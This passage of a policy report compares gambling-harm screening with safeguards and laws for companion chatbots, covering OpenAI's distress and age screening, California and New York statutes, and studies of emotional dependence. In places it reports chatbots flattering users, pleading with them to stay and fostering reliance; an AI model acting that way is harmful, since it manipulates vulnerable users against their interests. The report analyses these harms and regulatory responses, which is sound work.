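Whether a positive predictive value of 10% is acceptable depends on what is done about the people flagged. Dowling and colleagues intended their limits as public advice, like drinking guidelines, and argued that missing harm matters more there than warning people unnecessarily. Someone who gambles a little less than they safely could loses very little. If a company closed the account of everyone who exceeded the same limits, about nine in ten closures would be mistaken.

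Those surveys measured existing harm. In *Predicting future harm from gambling over a five-year period*, Currie, Hodgins and colleagues (2021) tested whether limits predict future harm by following 4,212 Canadian gamblers who had no gambling problem at the start. In one of their two samples, 17% of those who exceeded all three limits (on frequency, spending and share of income) experienced moderate harm within five years, compared with 5% of those who stayed within all three.

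Exceeding the limits is thus a warning sign, but five in six of the people who exceeded them came to no such harm. Screening by these limits could also miss most of the people who are harmed. If one gambler in five exceeded all three limits and the rest exceeded none, 34 of every 1,000 gamblers would be harmed after exceeding the limits and 40 after staying within them.

Mental illness, stressful life events, mistaken beliefs about gambling, and playing machines or casino games also predicted harm after Currie and colleagues accounted for the limits. A screen should therefore do better if it covers both the person and the pattern of play. The interaction view predicts this, though each factor may have added its own risk without interacting with the others.

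### What account data can detect

Online gambling operators record every bet and deposit, so they can look for subtler signs of problem gambling than total spending. Researchers usually judge a model that uses these records by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen player without a gambling problem. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

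Researchers have built many models to predict self-exclusion, because operators already record it. In *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2022) analysed 25,720 customers of three operators in six countries, 414 of whom barred themselves in the following month. The researchers trained models on five countries and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each country. The best models had AUCs from 0.67 in Spain to 0.79 in Austria.

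They also tried a simple rule that flagged anyone who had excluded themselves in the previous 30 days. It flagged 204 people and was right about 26 of them, a positive predictive value of 13%. Its specificity was above 99%, but it missed 388 of the 414 people who went on to exclude themselves.

Most of the useful signs were about how people gambled, such as making several deposits in one session, using many payment methods and changing their limits often. Once the models included these, adding the amount of money bet, lost or deposited did not improve the models' predictions in five of the six countries.

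Self-exclusion is a poor measure of harm. Many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and other people do so for unrelated reasons. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, describe an earlier study in which just over half of the customers who closed their accounts for six months had opened them within the previous week.

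Auer and Griffiths instead tried to predict scores of 8 or more on the PGSI. Their sample was 945 online casino players who had chosen to take the test on the operator's website, and 26% scored in the problem range. The better of their two models reached an AUC of 0.73, though they tested it on only about 189 people.

The problem gamblers had bet an average of €3,253 over the previous month, compared with €7,032 for the others. They probably bet less because 46% of them had taken a break from the site during that month, compared with 12% of the others. The number of breaks was also among the most important variables in the model, so the model may have partly detected people who already knew they had a problem and were trying to stop.

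The model also looks more useful in this sample than it would where problem gamblers are less common. Suppose the risk scores of problem gamblers and other players follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator is willing to wrongly flag 10% of the other players. A model this accurate would find about a third of the problem gamblers. About 54% of the players it flagged in this sample would be problem gamblers, compared with only about 9% on a site where 3% of customers had a gambling problem.

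Better data can improve on this. In France, models identified players with a PGSI score of 5 or more with an AUC of 0.83, using data from over 9,000 players across all of the country's licensed sites. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* reports that a system for detecting gambling problems on Quebec's state-run site remained stable when researchers tested it on a new group of players two and a half years later. A chatbot can change much more than a gambling site in that time, so a chatbot company would probably have to test its screening more often.

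Studies in this field check their models against substitutes for a doctor's diagnosis, according to *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review from November 2026.

Gambling operators already use such scores. The Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling* (2026) reports that the American bookmaker Fanatics uses a risk-scoring system called Neccton. Cancelling withdrawals or repeatedly running out of funds raises a customer's score. Staff then review the account and may message or suspend the customer. Auer developed Neccton, so he has a commercial interest in the technology he studies, although the accuracy figures he has published are modest.

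### Britain's financial risk checks

Gambling account data show how much someone loses, but not whether they can pay their rent. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to introduce checks that use credit records to find heavy spenders in financial difficulty. Rhodes (2026) explains in *Financial risk assessments update* that the checks look for defaults, arrears and debt management plans. They do not estimate a customer's income or cap spending.

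Under the final rules, gambling operators will check customers aged 25 or over whose deposits exceed their withdrawals by more than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. For younger customers, the thresholds are £750 and £2,000. The first stage covers only the largest operators and has a threshold of £5,000 in 24 hours (£2,500 for customers under 25). *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reported in November that the regulator would confirm this stage's timetable at the end of the year.

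Two-step screening makes sense when a problem is rare. The spending threshold first narrows the search to less than 3% of accounts, whose owners are more likely to be in financial trouble. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that the high spenders in a trial were two to five times as likely as comparable consumers to have defaulted on a debt in the previous year.

The checks miss anyone below the threshold. A low-paid worker who loses £900 a month in small amounts would never trigger one. Rhodes answers that credit data are too sensitive for operators to see at lower levels of spending, and that operators must watch all customers for other signs of harm.

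The pilot mainly tested whether the checks would run smoothly. Operators could complete 97% of them without asking for documents, compared with the 80% the government had expected. But no operator acted on the results during the pilot, so it could not show whether the checks protect anyone.

The records also have gaps. Credit agencies could return different findings for the same person, according to Racing Post's *Inconsistent results continue to plague Gambling Commission frictionless checks pilot*. Rhodes says these differences most likely mean an agency has underestimated someone's difficulties, in which case the checks will miss people more often than they raise false alarms. About 3% of checks found very little credit history, which the Gambling Commission treats as a sign of no financial risk. A 19-year-old who had never borrowed money could therefore pass the check while losing all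 his savings.

Gambling operators will decide how to respond to a flag. They might send the customer less marketing or help them set a deposit limit. The Gambling Commission says in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) that in the early stages it will not punish an operator for failing to act on a check, provided the operator meets its existing duties.

### Does contacting a player help?

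The best evidence on what to do after screening flags someone comes from Norway, where the state gambling company contacted customers with heavy losses. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 3,009 customers from the 0.5% who had lost the most. The researchers matched them in groups of three by age, sex and losses, then randomly assigned one person in each group to a telephone call, one to a letter and one to no contact.

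The callers asked customers to guess how much they had lost in the past year and offered to tell them the true figure. They then encouraged customers to think about their gambling and helped those who wanted to set limits. The average call took six minutes.

Over the next 12 months, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the house's advantage) fell by 30% after a call and 13% after a letter. They also fell by 7% among people who got neither, perhaps because some had gambled unusually heavily the year before. The call itself therefore seems to account for about 23 percentage points of the drop, a large effect for a six-minute conversation.

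The benefit of calling everyone is probably smaller than the researchers' graph suggests. The graph covers only the 596 of 1,003 groups of three in which the caller got through and the letter arrived. People who answer the phone and agree to talk may be readier to change than the matched customers in the comparison group. The company also could not see gambling that people did elsewhere.

By the end of the call, staff judged that 58% of heavy casino players were motivated to change, compared with 26% of heavy lottery players. Jonsson and colleagues found a similar but statistically uncertain difference in how much the two groups cut their losses.

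*Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024), a Swedish study, found smaller effects. It compared 1,420 high-risk customers who took a call with 1,504 the company could not reach. Over the next four weeks, 10% of those who took the call set a limit, compared with 5% of those not reached, and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 8%. More of those who took the call also stopped gambling altogether (18% compared with 15%), but that difference could have been due to chance. The comparison was not randomised, and three of the four researchers worked for the operator.

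The heaviest gamblers are the hardest to study without random assignment. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* examined 2,576 Dutch customers whom a tracking tool had flagged and the operator had contacted. The researchers could match only 1,592 of them with similar customers whom the operator had not contacted, and those without a match had gambled more.

In both Norway and Sweden, a state-owned company made the calls. A private operator that depends on its heaviest losers has less reason to discourage them, and it can use the same data to encourage them. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher who has worked on such systems, told the Washington Examiner that a company could reuse them to find the customers who respond most to promotions. Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health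 in Online Gambling*, write that operators increasingly use data analysis to make their sites seem more rewarding. Hopfgartner and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to reinforce problem gambling, though they argue that protecting customers earns loyalty.

Britain's rules forbid gambling operators to use the credit data commercially. A similar rule for chatbots would stop a company from using signs of emotional reliance to decide whom to offer a subscription, although none of these sources makes that comparison.

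### How chatbot companies screen

OpenAI uses several kinds of screening in ChatGPT. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it replies. That month it also introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's. If the software detects a possible risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. The company also looks for signs of mania, psychosis and emotional reliance, and it based the weekly estimates it published that October on these signs.

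OpenAI did not publish error rates with those estimates, so outsiders cannot work out what share of those flags are correct. Finding out would require clinicians to judge a sample of conversations the software flagged and a much larger sample of those it did not flag, without knowing which were which. The clinicians would not always agree, as OpenAI's tests of its model's replies showed.

A suicidal plan is probably easier to detect than emotional reliance, because a person may state the plan in a single message. A message such as "you're my best friend" is harder to interpret, since it could be a joke, a passing kindness or a statement of fact.

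In January 2026 OpenAI also began to predict users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, so the company can apply safeguards for teenagers. The system uses signs such as the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age the user gave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and some other content for flagged accounts.

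Teenagers are far more common than people in crisis, so a larger share of these flags should be right. Suppose one account in ten belongs to a minor and the system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of every million accounts, it would correctly flag 90,000 and wrongly flag 45,000, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. But with 800 million users, it would put 36 million adults in the version for teenagers.

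Some adults have complained of being mistaken for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they can correct the mistake through an outside company, which may ask for an official identity document or a video selfie. These complaints show that the system makes mistakes, but not how often. Even when a mistake is easy to fix, fixing it can mean giving up some privacy.

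Age is a crude guide to who needs protection. The system could identify every teenager correctly and still fail to protect a suicidal 30-year-old. The restrictions The Decoder lists also concern content, whereas Bernstein blames chatbots' humanlike manner and flattery for emotional dependence. A teenager who never asks for blocked content could become just as attached to a chatbot even with the restrictions.

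### What can go wrong after a flag

Screening for distress means having software scan some of the most private things people write. If staff review the flagged conversations, strangers read them too. At the 12% positive predictive value in the example above, about seven in eight of the conversations staff read would come from people who were not at risk.

Screening may also change what users say. Some of the companion chatbot users Eom and colleagues interviewed said that safety features made them feel judged. A user who learns that certain words trigger a warning can choose other words, or move to a chatbot that does not monitor its users. The company would then see fewer signs of distress and could mistake this for an improvement. Rhodes, of Britain's gambling regulator, similarly warns that customers may move to illegal sites if operators respond to every flag by demanding bank statements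 or closing the account.

Alerting a parent is a more serious step. It could save the life of a teenager who has hidden suicidal thoughts from a caring family. But it could also reveal a teenager's sexuality to hostile parents, or tell a violent father that his child has been talking about him. Adults could choose a trusted contact in advance, which would give them more control, but the most isolated users may have nobody to choose.

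Harm that builds slowly is the hardest to detect. A person whose friendships are fading may never mention it, and each conversation may look harmless. In the case of the software developer whom Treuer and Incze treated, a screen for alarming messages alone might have flagged her late or not at all. A screen that tracked changes in her habits could have detected her growing late-night use months earlier.

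A rule based on hours alone would produce many false alarms, because many people have late nights and busy months. In Hopfgartner and colleagues' study, how people gambled was more informative than how much they spent. Similarly, repeatedly saying goodbye to a chatbot and then staying could be a better sign of trouble than total time spent, but this is only a hypothesis.

### The case for screening

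Most users would never notice screening (almost 99% in the example with one million users), but a change to the product affects everyone, including people who enjoy the feature and are not harmed by it.

Screening can also help people whom a safer design would not. Some users are already planning suicide when they open the chatbot. Removing the chatbot's flattery or its pleas to keep chatting would not solve their problem, but a well-timed referral to a helpline might. People on both sides of the dispute can accept this argument because it does not depend on whether the chatbot contributed to the crisis.

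A screen with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. The screen in the example raised about 7.4 false alarms for every person it correctly flagged, so acting on a flag is worthwhile if the benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the harm to a person who is not. A more careful reply or a helpline number could easily meet that threshold. Sending police to someone's home usually would not, unless staff had first confirmed that the danger was immediate.

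If a safer model serves ordinary users just as well, a company should give it to everyone, because giving it only to users flagged by a screen would leave 150 of the 1,500 people at risk with the less safe one. Screening is more useful for responses that would be too slow, expensive or intrusive to apply to all users, such as a review by trained staff or a call to a parent.

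## Limits that apply to every chatbot user

A limit on every user doesn't require identifying the people at risk, so it avoids the false alarms and monitoring that come with screening. But it also restricts people who would never have come to harm. The limits that companies and governments have adopted for companion chatbots change how the model behaves, how long people can use it, what they are told about it, or who can use it.

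Most of these limits apply only to users under 18. They combine the vulnerability and product accounts by using age as a rough sign of vulnerability and changing the product for the whole age group.

### How the model behaves

Companies can train or instruct a model to stop inviting attachment. Two American states passed laws in 2026 that require this for children.

Adam's Law, a California law named after Adam Raine, requires companies to take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). These include discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and giving praise out of proportion to the context. The duties start on 1 July 2027.

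New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including any flattery, personal opinions, claims of a relationship with the user, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation, except customer service bots, narrow research or technical tools, and systems for a company's internal use. Users whose age the company has not checked also get the restricted version, so the law affects adults who refuse an age check.

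Read literally, the New York law would stop a history chatbot from speaking to a 15-year-old as Abraham Lincoln, or a writing tutor chatbot from telling her which of two opening sentences it preferred. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each message separately, 1,000 flattering messages could cost a company up to $25 million, so some companies may find it safer to turn teenagers away. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), the Business Council's memo against an earlier version, argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, thinks several of the law's categories are vague. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that she asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

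New York's rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. A chatbot may not use anything personal that a child told it in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has stopped eating, the chatbot may not use this on Tuesday. California also turns memory off by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

The trials described earlier support banning chatbots from pleading with users to stay more clearly than they support limits on warmth or memory. A mild limit on warmth could increase attachment. The trials of warmth and of manipulative goodbyes recruited only adults, so their results may not apply to children.

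*AI Chatbots* (2026), a staff report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed.

### Time limits

A break reminder interrupts a long session and lets the user decide whether to stop. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires one every three hours for users the company knows are minors. At least seven other states have modelled proposals on SB 243. JCOTS would require a reminder every two hours for all users, and a summary of their use at the end of each session.

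A three-hour threshold for reminders misses a lot of heavy use. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. His sleep and work suffered, but he spent only about two hours a day with them, which would not have reached the threshold even in a single sitting. Reminders are also easy to ignore, and messages about deposit limits persuaded very few gamblers to set one.

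Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day on a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The cap does not rely on a child having the self-control to end an absorbing conversation, and in gambling, mandatory limits have generally worked better than voluntary ones. However, the daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child with three companies' apps could still spend six hours a day with chatbots. The cap also covers every kind of use, so if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, two hours of homework help could use up the day's allowance.

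Nobody can evaluate California's cap before it begins in July 2027, and JCOTS describes the available policies in general as untested. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including break reminders, and the deletion has no delayed start date. The old duties therefore appear to end in January 2027, six months before the new ones begin. If companies switch off the reminders during that gap, researchers could check whether children's sessions get longer.

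### Notices that the user is talking to a machine

A notice can correct a false belief, so it mainly helps people who hold one. SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and it requires notices for all known minors. Bernstein quotes a New York bill whose blunter notice would have told AI companion users that "It is unable to feel emotion."

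The software developer falsely believed that her husband was writing the chatbot's replies. Her doctors explained how chatbots work as one part of her treatment, so her recovery doesn't show that an explanation alone would have helped. Delusions usually resist correction, so a line of text on the screen would probably have done little.

Most people who become attached to a chatbot know what it is. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit post from a Replika user who wrote, "I know this is an AI, a program". The user still worried about what would happen to the chatbot if they could no longer talk to it, and the thought upset them so much that they had avoided the chatbot for about a day. A notice saying that the chatbot is an AI would not have told this user anything new.

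Notices might also do harm. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human could distress people who turn to one because they feel alone. They also point out that some people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human, so a reminder may not make them more cautious. Their argument draws on research into why people use chatbots, not on tests of the notices. Companies could run such tests cheaply by randomly varying the wording and timing. Timing may matter a great deal, because a notice on a fixed schedule could appear just after someone has disclosed a suicidal thought.

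### Who can use the product

A ban for minors prevents every harm the product would have done to the children it keeps out, including harms nobody has identified yet. It also denies those children every benefit, and it depends on age checks that mistakenly let in some minors and block some adults.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar minors from AI companions altogether. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, proposed a narrower ban. It would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The ban was broader than it looks, because chatbots' replies are unpredictable and a company can seldom rule out a harmful one. Much would have depended on how courts interpreted "foreseeably".

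Other bills would let children use companions with a parent's consent. Bernstein objects that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them. This objection is weaker against Adam's Law, which keeps the strictest settings on until a parent changes them. A child who hides the app from their parents would therefore keep those settings, unless the child has lied about their age.

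### Three abrupt changes

Companies have sometimes changed or withdrawn a companion overnight. These changes are natural experiments of a sort, though nobody designed them to measure harm.

Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Vasiliu summarises an exploratory study of one Reddit community, where users reacted to the removal with grief, anger and distress. Many had turned to Replika because of loneliness, trauma or unmet needs, and the change took away a way of coping. Vasiliu concludes that particular features, rather than AI companionship itself, greatly increase the risk of compulsive use. The study can't support that conclusion, because it didn't compare these users with people who had lost a different feature or never had this one. Posts in one community also can't show what share of users were upset or how many moved to another app. Users who felt relieved, or who had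 already left, had less reason to post. Replika restored the feature for existing users the following month, so there was little time to observe any lasting effect.

The man with five virtual lovers went through a gentler change than Replika's users, who lost the feature without a choice. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and to leave out romantic themes, so he still had characters to talk to. He gradually improved over the next ten days, though one case can't show that the change caused the improvement.

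Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. This is potentially the most informative of the three changes, because 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep and use of other chatbots, just as they could compare gamblers on either side of Britain's age threshold for slot stakes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Character.AI's records could show that teenagers stopped using its chatbots, but not whether they then spent more time with friends, switched to ChatGPT or found an app with fewer safeguards. Adult users may soon lose access too, since the company is bankrupt and looking for a buyer.

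OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of withdrawing it in August 2025, but permanently retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. That is a poor measure of how many people had been attached to it, because OpenAI had restricted it to paying customers after the first withdrawal. Even so, 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people. The figure also doesn't show where those users went afterwards.

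Distress after a change is evidence that these users were attached to the chatbot, but it does not show that the chatbot had harmed them or that they were worse off a year later without it. The distress is also easier to see than any benefit of the change, because people post about a loss on the day it happens, while a friendship might take months to recover.

Knox and colleagues list two potentially harmful traits of companions, which are that they can be discontinued and that the relationship has no natural end. They point to the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept Tamagotchis found a partner and moved away instead. A company that has to close a companion could write a similar ending for it. This idea still needs testing, but it would be easy to try.

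### The laws compared

The table shows the status of the main laws and proposals and whether each mainly targets the product or vulnerable users, including children and people in crisis.

| Measure | Status | Main limits | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Suicide protocol for all users; notices and break reminders for minors | Mainly vulnerable users |
| California Adam's Law | Signed; most duties start July 2027 | Time caps, memory off by default and 14 restricted behaviours for minors; risk assessments and audits | Both |
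| New York's 2025 law | In force | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts | Vulnerable users |
| New York's 2026 law | Starts January 2027 | Twelve features banned for minors and users of unchecked age | Product |
| US KIDS Act | Passed the House | Notices, crisis resources and three-hour break reminders for minors | Mainly vulnerable users |
| US GUARD Act | Introduced | No AI companions for minors; notices for all users | Both |
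| EU AI Act | Applies in stages | Notices; bans on some manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable groups | Both |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Two-hour reminders for all; extra protection for minors and people in crisis | Both |

American states passed 16 chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and ten of them had specific provisions for minors. The focus on children is partly political. JCOTS explains that a White House executive order discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, but only limited research on minors.

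Adam's Law combines the two accounts most fully, but it has gaps in how it addresses each. It requires companies to assess the risk of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". A company could overlook a feature that harms only children who are already depressed, which is the pattern the interaction view predicts. Suicide would probably still count, because the law covers physical harm separately and does not apply the "reasonable child" standard to it. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. OpenAI would not be exempt, but most apps built specifically for companionship probably would be.

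Under a new California law, when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a parent with a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reports that companies will have to alert parents. The law does not require a company to notify the parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger, which partly answers the worry about hostile or violent parents. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

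The two states also enforce their laws differently. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, without having to show that a child was harmed. In California, public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child. Families there can sue too, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. California's private lawsuits will therefore mostly concern severe cases, while New York can act against a feature that affects many children mildly.

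Parts of the EU's AI Act apply to AI companions, although legislators did not write it specifically for them. The Act requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative techniques, which limits the product itself, and systems that exploit people's age or disability, which protects vulnerable users. Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, which would be hard to prove for gradual effects such as a loss of friendships. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

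China's draft rules were written specifically for human-like AI services. Besides the reminders, they required companies to have a person take over a conversation when a user threatened suicide, and to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. They also prohibited companies from designing services to replace users' social lives. No American state law described here requires a human takeover, which would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

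### Treating bans as recalls

Bernstein argues that a ban on AI companions for children is a product recall, which takes an unsafe product off the market until the manufacturer fixes it. She wants new companions to need approval before sale, as drugs do, and a public authority to have the power to recall those already in use.

Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot had working safeguards and did not encourage excessive use or displace human relationships. After launch, it would have to report harmful effects and changes in how people used the product, including hours of use. A regulator would seldom need to order a recall. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary because companies know the government can intervene. Bernstein notes that carmakers can now fix some defects with a remote software update and suggests that chatbot companies could do the same.

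She also argues that a refusal need not be final. The US Food and Drug Administration first responds to more than a third of drug applications with a letter listing their deficiencies, and most companies that reapply eventually win approval.

Chatbots are least comparable to drugs when it comes to proving safety. To show that fewer than one user in 10,000 had a crisis in a given month, a company would need about 30,000 people to use the chatbot for a month without a single crisis. Some people in a group that large would have a crisis even without the chatbot, so the company would also need a comparison group and many more participants. Showing that a chatbot does not displace friendships could take years, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times. Under Adam's Law, which is less demanding, a company must assess the risks itself before releasing each new or substantially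 changed chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but it does not need a regulator's approval.

The word "recall" also fits some products better than others. A general assistant could return to the market after a redesign, because it can still help with homework without romantic role-play. An app sold as a friend could not meet a rule against simulating friendship without becoming a different product, so a recall under that rule would be a permanent ban for children.

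Bernstein argues that the distress of adults whose companions changed is a reason to act quickly, before more people come to depend on them. This is a good argument for restricting new users, but the same distress is a reason to give existing users notice and make changes gradually. Removing a harmful feature overnight by remote update would be much like what Replika did.

Her proposal for compulsory reporting is useful even without the rest. Companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes, and researchers need it to find out how harm is distributed. JCOTS also recommends that companies report crises and complaints to state agencies, and that its own staff review the results after a year. A company that looks harder for crises will report more of them, so the reports would need careful reading.

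### What people could lose

Some people may depend on the features that regulators want to remove. Knox and colleagues mention possible gains in well-being, autonomy and relationships with other people. They also cite research on simple voice assistants that help autistic adolescents, people with limited mobility and people with multiple sclerosis. The voice assistant research is evidence about assistive technology more than companionship, but a person who cannot easily leave the house may value both.

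Knox and colleagues define harm as leaving a user worse off than they would be without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. They do not count a missed benefit as a harm. This definition is reasonable for judging a product, but using it to judge a ban would leave out the ban's main drawback, which is that users miss the companion's benefits.

How much users lose depends on the limit. Someone who is housebound loses almost nothing if the chatbot stops pleading with them to stay. They might lose a lot under a two-hour cap, and a ban would take away the companion itself. The short trials found that using a chatbot had little average effect on loneliness, which suggests that most people would lose little, but a few isolated people could lose a great deal without changing the average much.

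Critics also object that governments should not decide what relationships adults may have, even with software. Bernstein replies that societies already accept this kind of protection for drugs and medical devices. But adults can legally drink and gamble, so the comparison does not settle how strictly governments should regulate companion chatbots. The case for intervention is stronger for children, who have less experience and usually do not choose the rules they live under.

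JCOTS suggests a compromise for adults. By default, the chatbot would limit flattery, avoid a humanlike manner and not engage in romantic or sexual conversation. Only users who created an account could turn on more intimate features. This would protect people who come for help with work and gradually start using the chatbot as a companion, as some Character.AI users seem to have done. It would do much less for people who want a companion from the start, since they would change the settings immediately. If harm is concentrated in that second group, the compromise would preserve choice but prevent little severe harm.

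### Free speech and evasion

In the United States, companies may argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. JCOTS adds that users may have a right to receive it, since the amendment also protects the right to listen. Bernstein thinks her proposal would survive such a challenge because it regulates how a product works rather than the ideas it expresses. She cites the Garcia case, where the court refused to treat chatbot output as protected speech, and a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor through defective design.

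Neither case answers the question. The judge in Garcia ruled only at an early stage, before the case settled, and a jury's verdict on social media design does not decide what the Constitution allows legislators to ban. The risk also varies with the type of limit. A court could more easily see New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions as restrictions on speech than a cap on session length, because the bans depend on the content of the chatbot's messages and the cap applies whatever it writes.

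Users can also move to products that ignore the rules. Bernstein would require Apple and Google to remove non-compliant apps from their American stores, and she notes that the United States has used payment companies to restrict access to online gambling. These measures would stop many casual users, but they would be less effective against websites and have almost no effect on open models that people can run on their own computers.

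A limit can fail even if only some users evade it. Suppose a limit halves the risk for people who stay with a chatbot, but those who leave move to an app twice as risky as the original. Total harm would rise if more than a third of users left. If the new app were only as risky as the old one, the limit would reduce harm as long as anyone stayed. Regulators therefore need to know where people go after a restriction as well as how many leave. In Norway, researchers could check this by asking the same people about other forms of gambling before and after the slot machines disappeared. A similar survey of teenagers in New York would have to begin before 1 January 2027.

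## Who pays for the research

A survey of New York teenagers before and after the new law would cost money, and it would be more useful if chatbot companies shared their usage records. Companies often have the most money and data to offer. Gambling researchers have argued for years about how accepting money and data from companies affects a research field.

### How funding can mislead without a false result

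Funders can influence what a field believes by choosing which questions get studied. Suppose researchers could run ten good studies of personal traits that predict harm and ten of product features that cause it, and each study would find a risk factor. If companies pay for nine studies of traits and one of features, readers will learn about nine risk factors in people and one in products, and all ten findings will be true. Similarly, tobacco companies supported genetic research for decades as part of a search for explanations of smokers' diseases that did not involve cigarettes, according to *A public health approach to gambling regulation* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2021).

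The choice of study design matters too. A company that paid only for trials as small as the Replika experiment could truthfully and repeatedly report finding no significant harm, even if its product caused some.

Companies can also decide who gets data. *Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), a study of how gambling research is produced, found that operators refused or ignored most requests for access. Researchers learned to first earn an operator's trust with work that was uncritical or commercially useful.

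A company that controls publication can distort the evidence even if every published study is sound. Suppose a feature lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, and ten equally good studies estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1. If the company releases only the five smallest estimates, their average will be about 0.13, and the harm will look about a third smaller than it is. Non-disclosure agreements make this kind of selection hard to detect. Cassidy and colleagues say operators often required academics who worked for them to sign such agreements.

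The last route is dependence on the next grant, which may lead a researcher to avoid a question without anyone asking them to. Some pressure is more direct. Near the end of a project that an industry-funded trust had helped pay for, the trust asked Cassidy to submit her press releases for approval, and she declined.

### The gambling record

For *Fair Game*, Cassidy and colleagues interviewed 109 researchers, policymakers and people in the gambling industry across Europe, Australia, North America, Hong Kong and Macau. They concluded that funding favoured "safe" ideas, above all the study of problem gamblers, over questions about games, companies and the governments that tax them. Interviews can show how such pressure works but not how often it changes a study, and people with a grievance may have been keener to talk. The European Research Council paid for the work, so it did not depend on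 the industry.

Their main British example was the Responsible Gambling Trust, a charity that later became GambleAware. Gambling companies funded it through voluntary donations. The trust planned to spend £5.3 million in the year to March 2014, only 10% of it on research. Its chairman, Neil Goulden, also chaired the bookmakers' trade association and wrote in 2013 that problem gambling was "about the individual and not any specific gambling product". Of the 27 interviewees who discussed the trust, 18 seriously doubted its independence. Eleven researchers said they would not apply to it, some because of the conflict of interest and others because its grants were too small.

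If critical researchers refuse a funder's money, those who accept it will be more sympathetic to the industry on average, even if the funder never turns down a critical proposal. But many gambling researchers had few alternatives to such funding. *Systems of funding for gambling research* (2020), by the Canadian research organisation GREO, notes that general research councils expected the specialised gambling charities to pay for gambling research.

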